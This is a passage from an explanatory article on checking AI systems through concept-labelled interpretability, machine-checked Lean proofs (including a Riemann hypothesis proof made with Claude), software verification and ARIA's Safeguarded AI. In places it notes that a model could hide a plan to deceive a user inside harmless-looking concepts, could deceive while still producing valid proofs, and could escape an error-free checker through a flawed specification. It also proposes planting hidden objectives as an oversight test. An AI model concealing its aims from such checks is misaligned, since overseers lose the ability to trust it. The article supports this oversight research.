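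The named concepts can also carry information that their labels don't describe. The sum shows how each active concept affects the next word, but the underlying transformer determines how active each concept is, and naming the concepts doesn't make that computation readable. A plan to deceive a user might appear only as a harmless-looking mixture of *finance*, *politeness* and *advice*. Like the entries of a sparse autoencoder, the concepts have no roles, and their exact strengths could carry additional information.

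By the company's own figures, the design reduces performance only slightly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that editing concepts while the model was running reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. One of the methods copies the concept pattern of "I cannot help with that" into the model's response. The results show that the concept layer affects the output, but they are weak evidence that individual labels are accurate, because copying any internal state that leads to a refusal should work. Someone also has to know which prompts are harmful. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method. A more informative test would be to plant a hidden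 objective in the model, as Marks and colleagues did with theirs, and check whether outside investigators could find it in the named concepts.

### A proof that nobody had to understand

Checking outputs works with any network, however unreadable. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture central to the study of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code that a computer can check.

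The next day, the Lean community certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). None of the checks involved Claude's activations or required anyone to follow the argument, and a German news report, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), noted that nobody had yet understood it. The principle, as Langley explains in *We have proof automation now* (2026), is that once the statement is right, the proof only has to exist, at least in theory.

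The certification answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Is the formal statement right? Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's mathematics library well before the proof appeared. Experts had vetted the library's statement, so Alpöge couldn't adapt it to suit his proof.
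2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one line.

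Checkers can have bugs too, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) refers to two reports from August on flaws in Lean's own checker. Lean now comes with several more checkers, including con-leche. If standard set theory is consistent, con-leche's design can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof of this property, under close human supervision. A version in another programming language guards against errors in the software that runs con-leche.

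### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a natural-looking Lean version that accidentally allows zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it has no valid proof and people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

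Reading the statement can be a lot of work. Another AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He also found that about 38 of the 290 Lean files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October 2026 don't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that they did.

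The same thing can happen with software. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a specification that uses a condition defined to be always true. A checker can accept a proof that a program meets the specification, but the proof guarantees nothing.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because experts had already agreed on its formal statement. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of "this advice is good for the user" or "this plan leaves people in control".

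The certificate would be just as good if Claude had been trying to deceive Alpöge. This helps an overseer who doesn't trust the model, but it also means that a valid proof is no evidence about the model's aims. Nor does a valid proof guarantee that the files are safe to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before trying to compile them, because such code could in theory delete his files. The checks on the exported Riemann proof avoided this danger because the exported file can't run any code.

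### Proofs about software

Engineers have long been able to prove properties of programs, but the proofs take a lot of work. Langley recalls that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the tested code fail. Ordinary testing could never cover all those inputs. The proofs came to about 180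 million lines, and writing them exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard. This is a stronger property than never crashing, because a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proof was possible because people had already written down what the code should do.

Proofs about ordinary software can also help to contain an AI system. In August, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that, under listed assumptions, the seL4 operating system kernel prevents programs on one common type of processor from learning information without authorisation. The guarantee would also apply to a program run by a hostile AI. But it covers only access to information, so an AI that is allowed to send emails could still send misleading ones.

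### Safeguarded AI's change of plan

The British research agency ARIA set out to obtain similar guarantees for physical systems, such as power grids. Its £59 million programme, described in *Safeguarded AI*, began as an attempt to put the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal into practice. ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

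The programme has since changed course. ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI because it expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on general tools for writing and checking proofs, with cybersecurity as their first application. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents.

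On physical systems, ARIA highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply process, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. This groundwork is useful, but it does not yet show that a proof made a physical system safer.

Ammann hopes AI can find *certificates* for physical systems that a neural network controls. Certificates are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves the gap between a room's temperature and its target at every step. If the gap starts at 4 degrees, its square falls from 16 to 4 to 1, and so on. A quantity that always falls in this way, called a Lyapunov function, proves that the temperature approaches the target. The checker has to confirm that the quantity falls from every possible state, but nobody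 has to find a variable for temperature inside the network. The proof applies only to the mathematical model of the room, which could be wrong if a window is open.

As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme aims to use AI to help with these too, but she acknowledges that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. A model that helps draft a specification could leave out an important condition, and a proof checker could not detect the omission.
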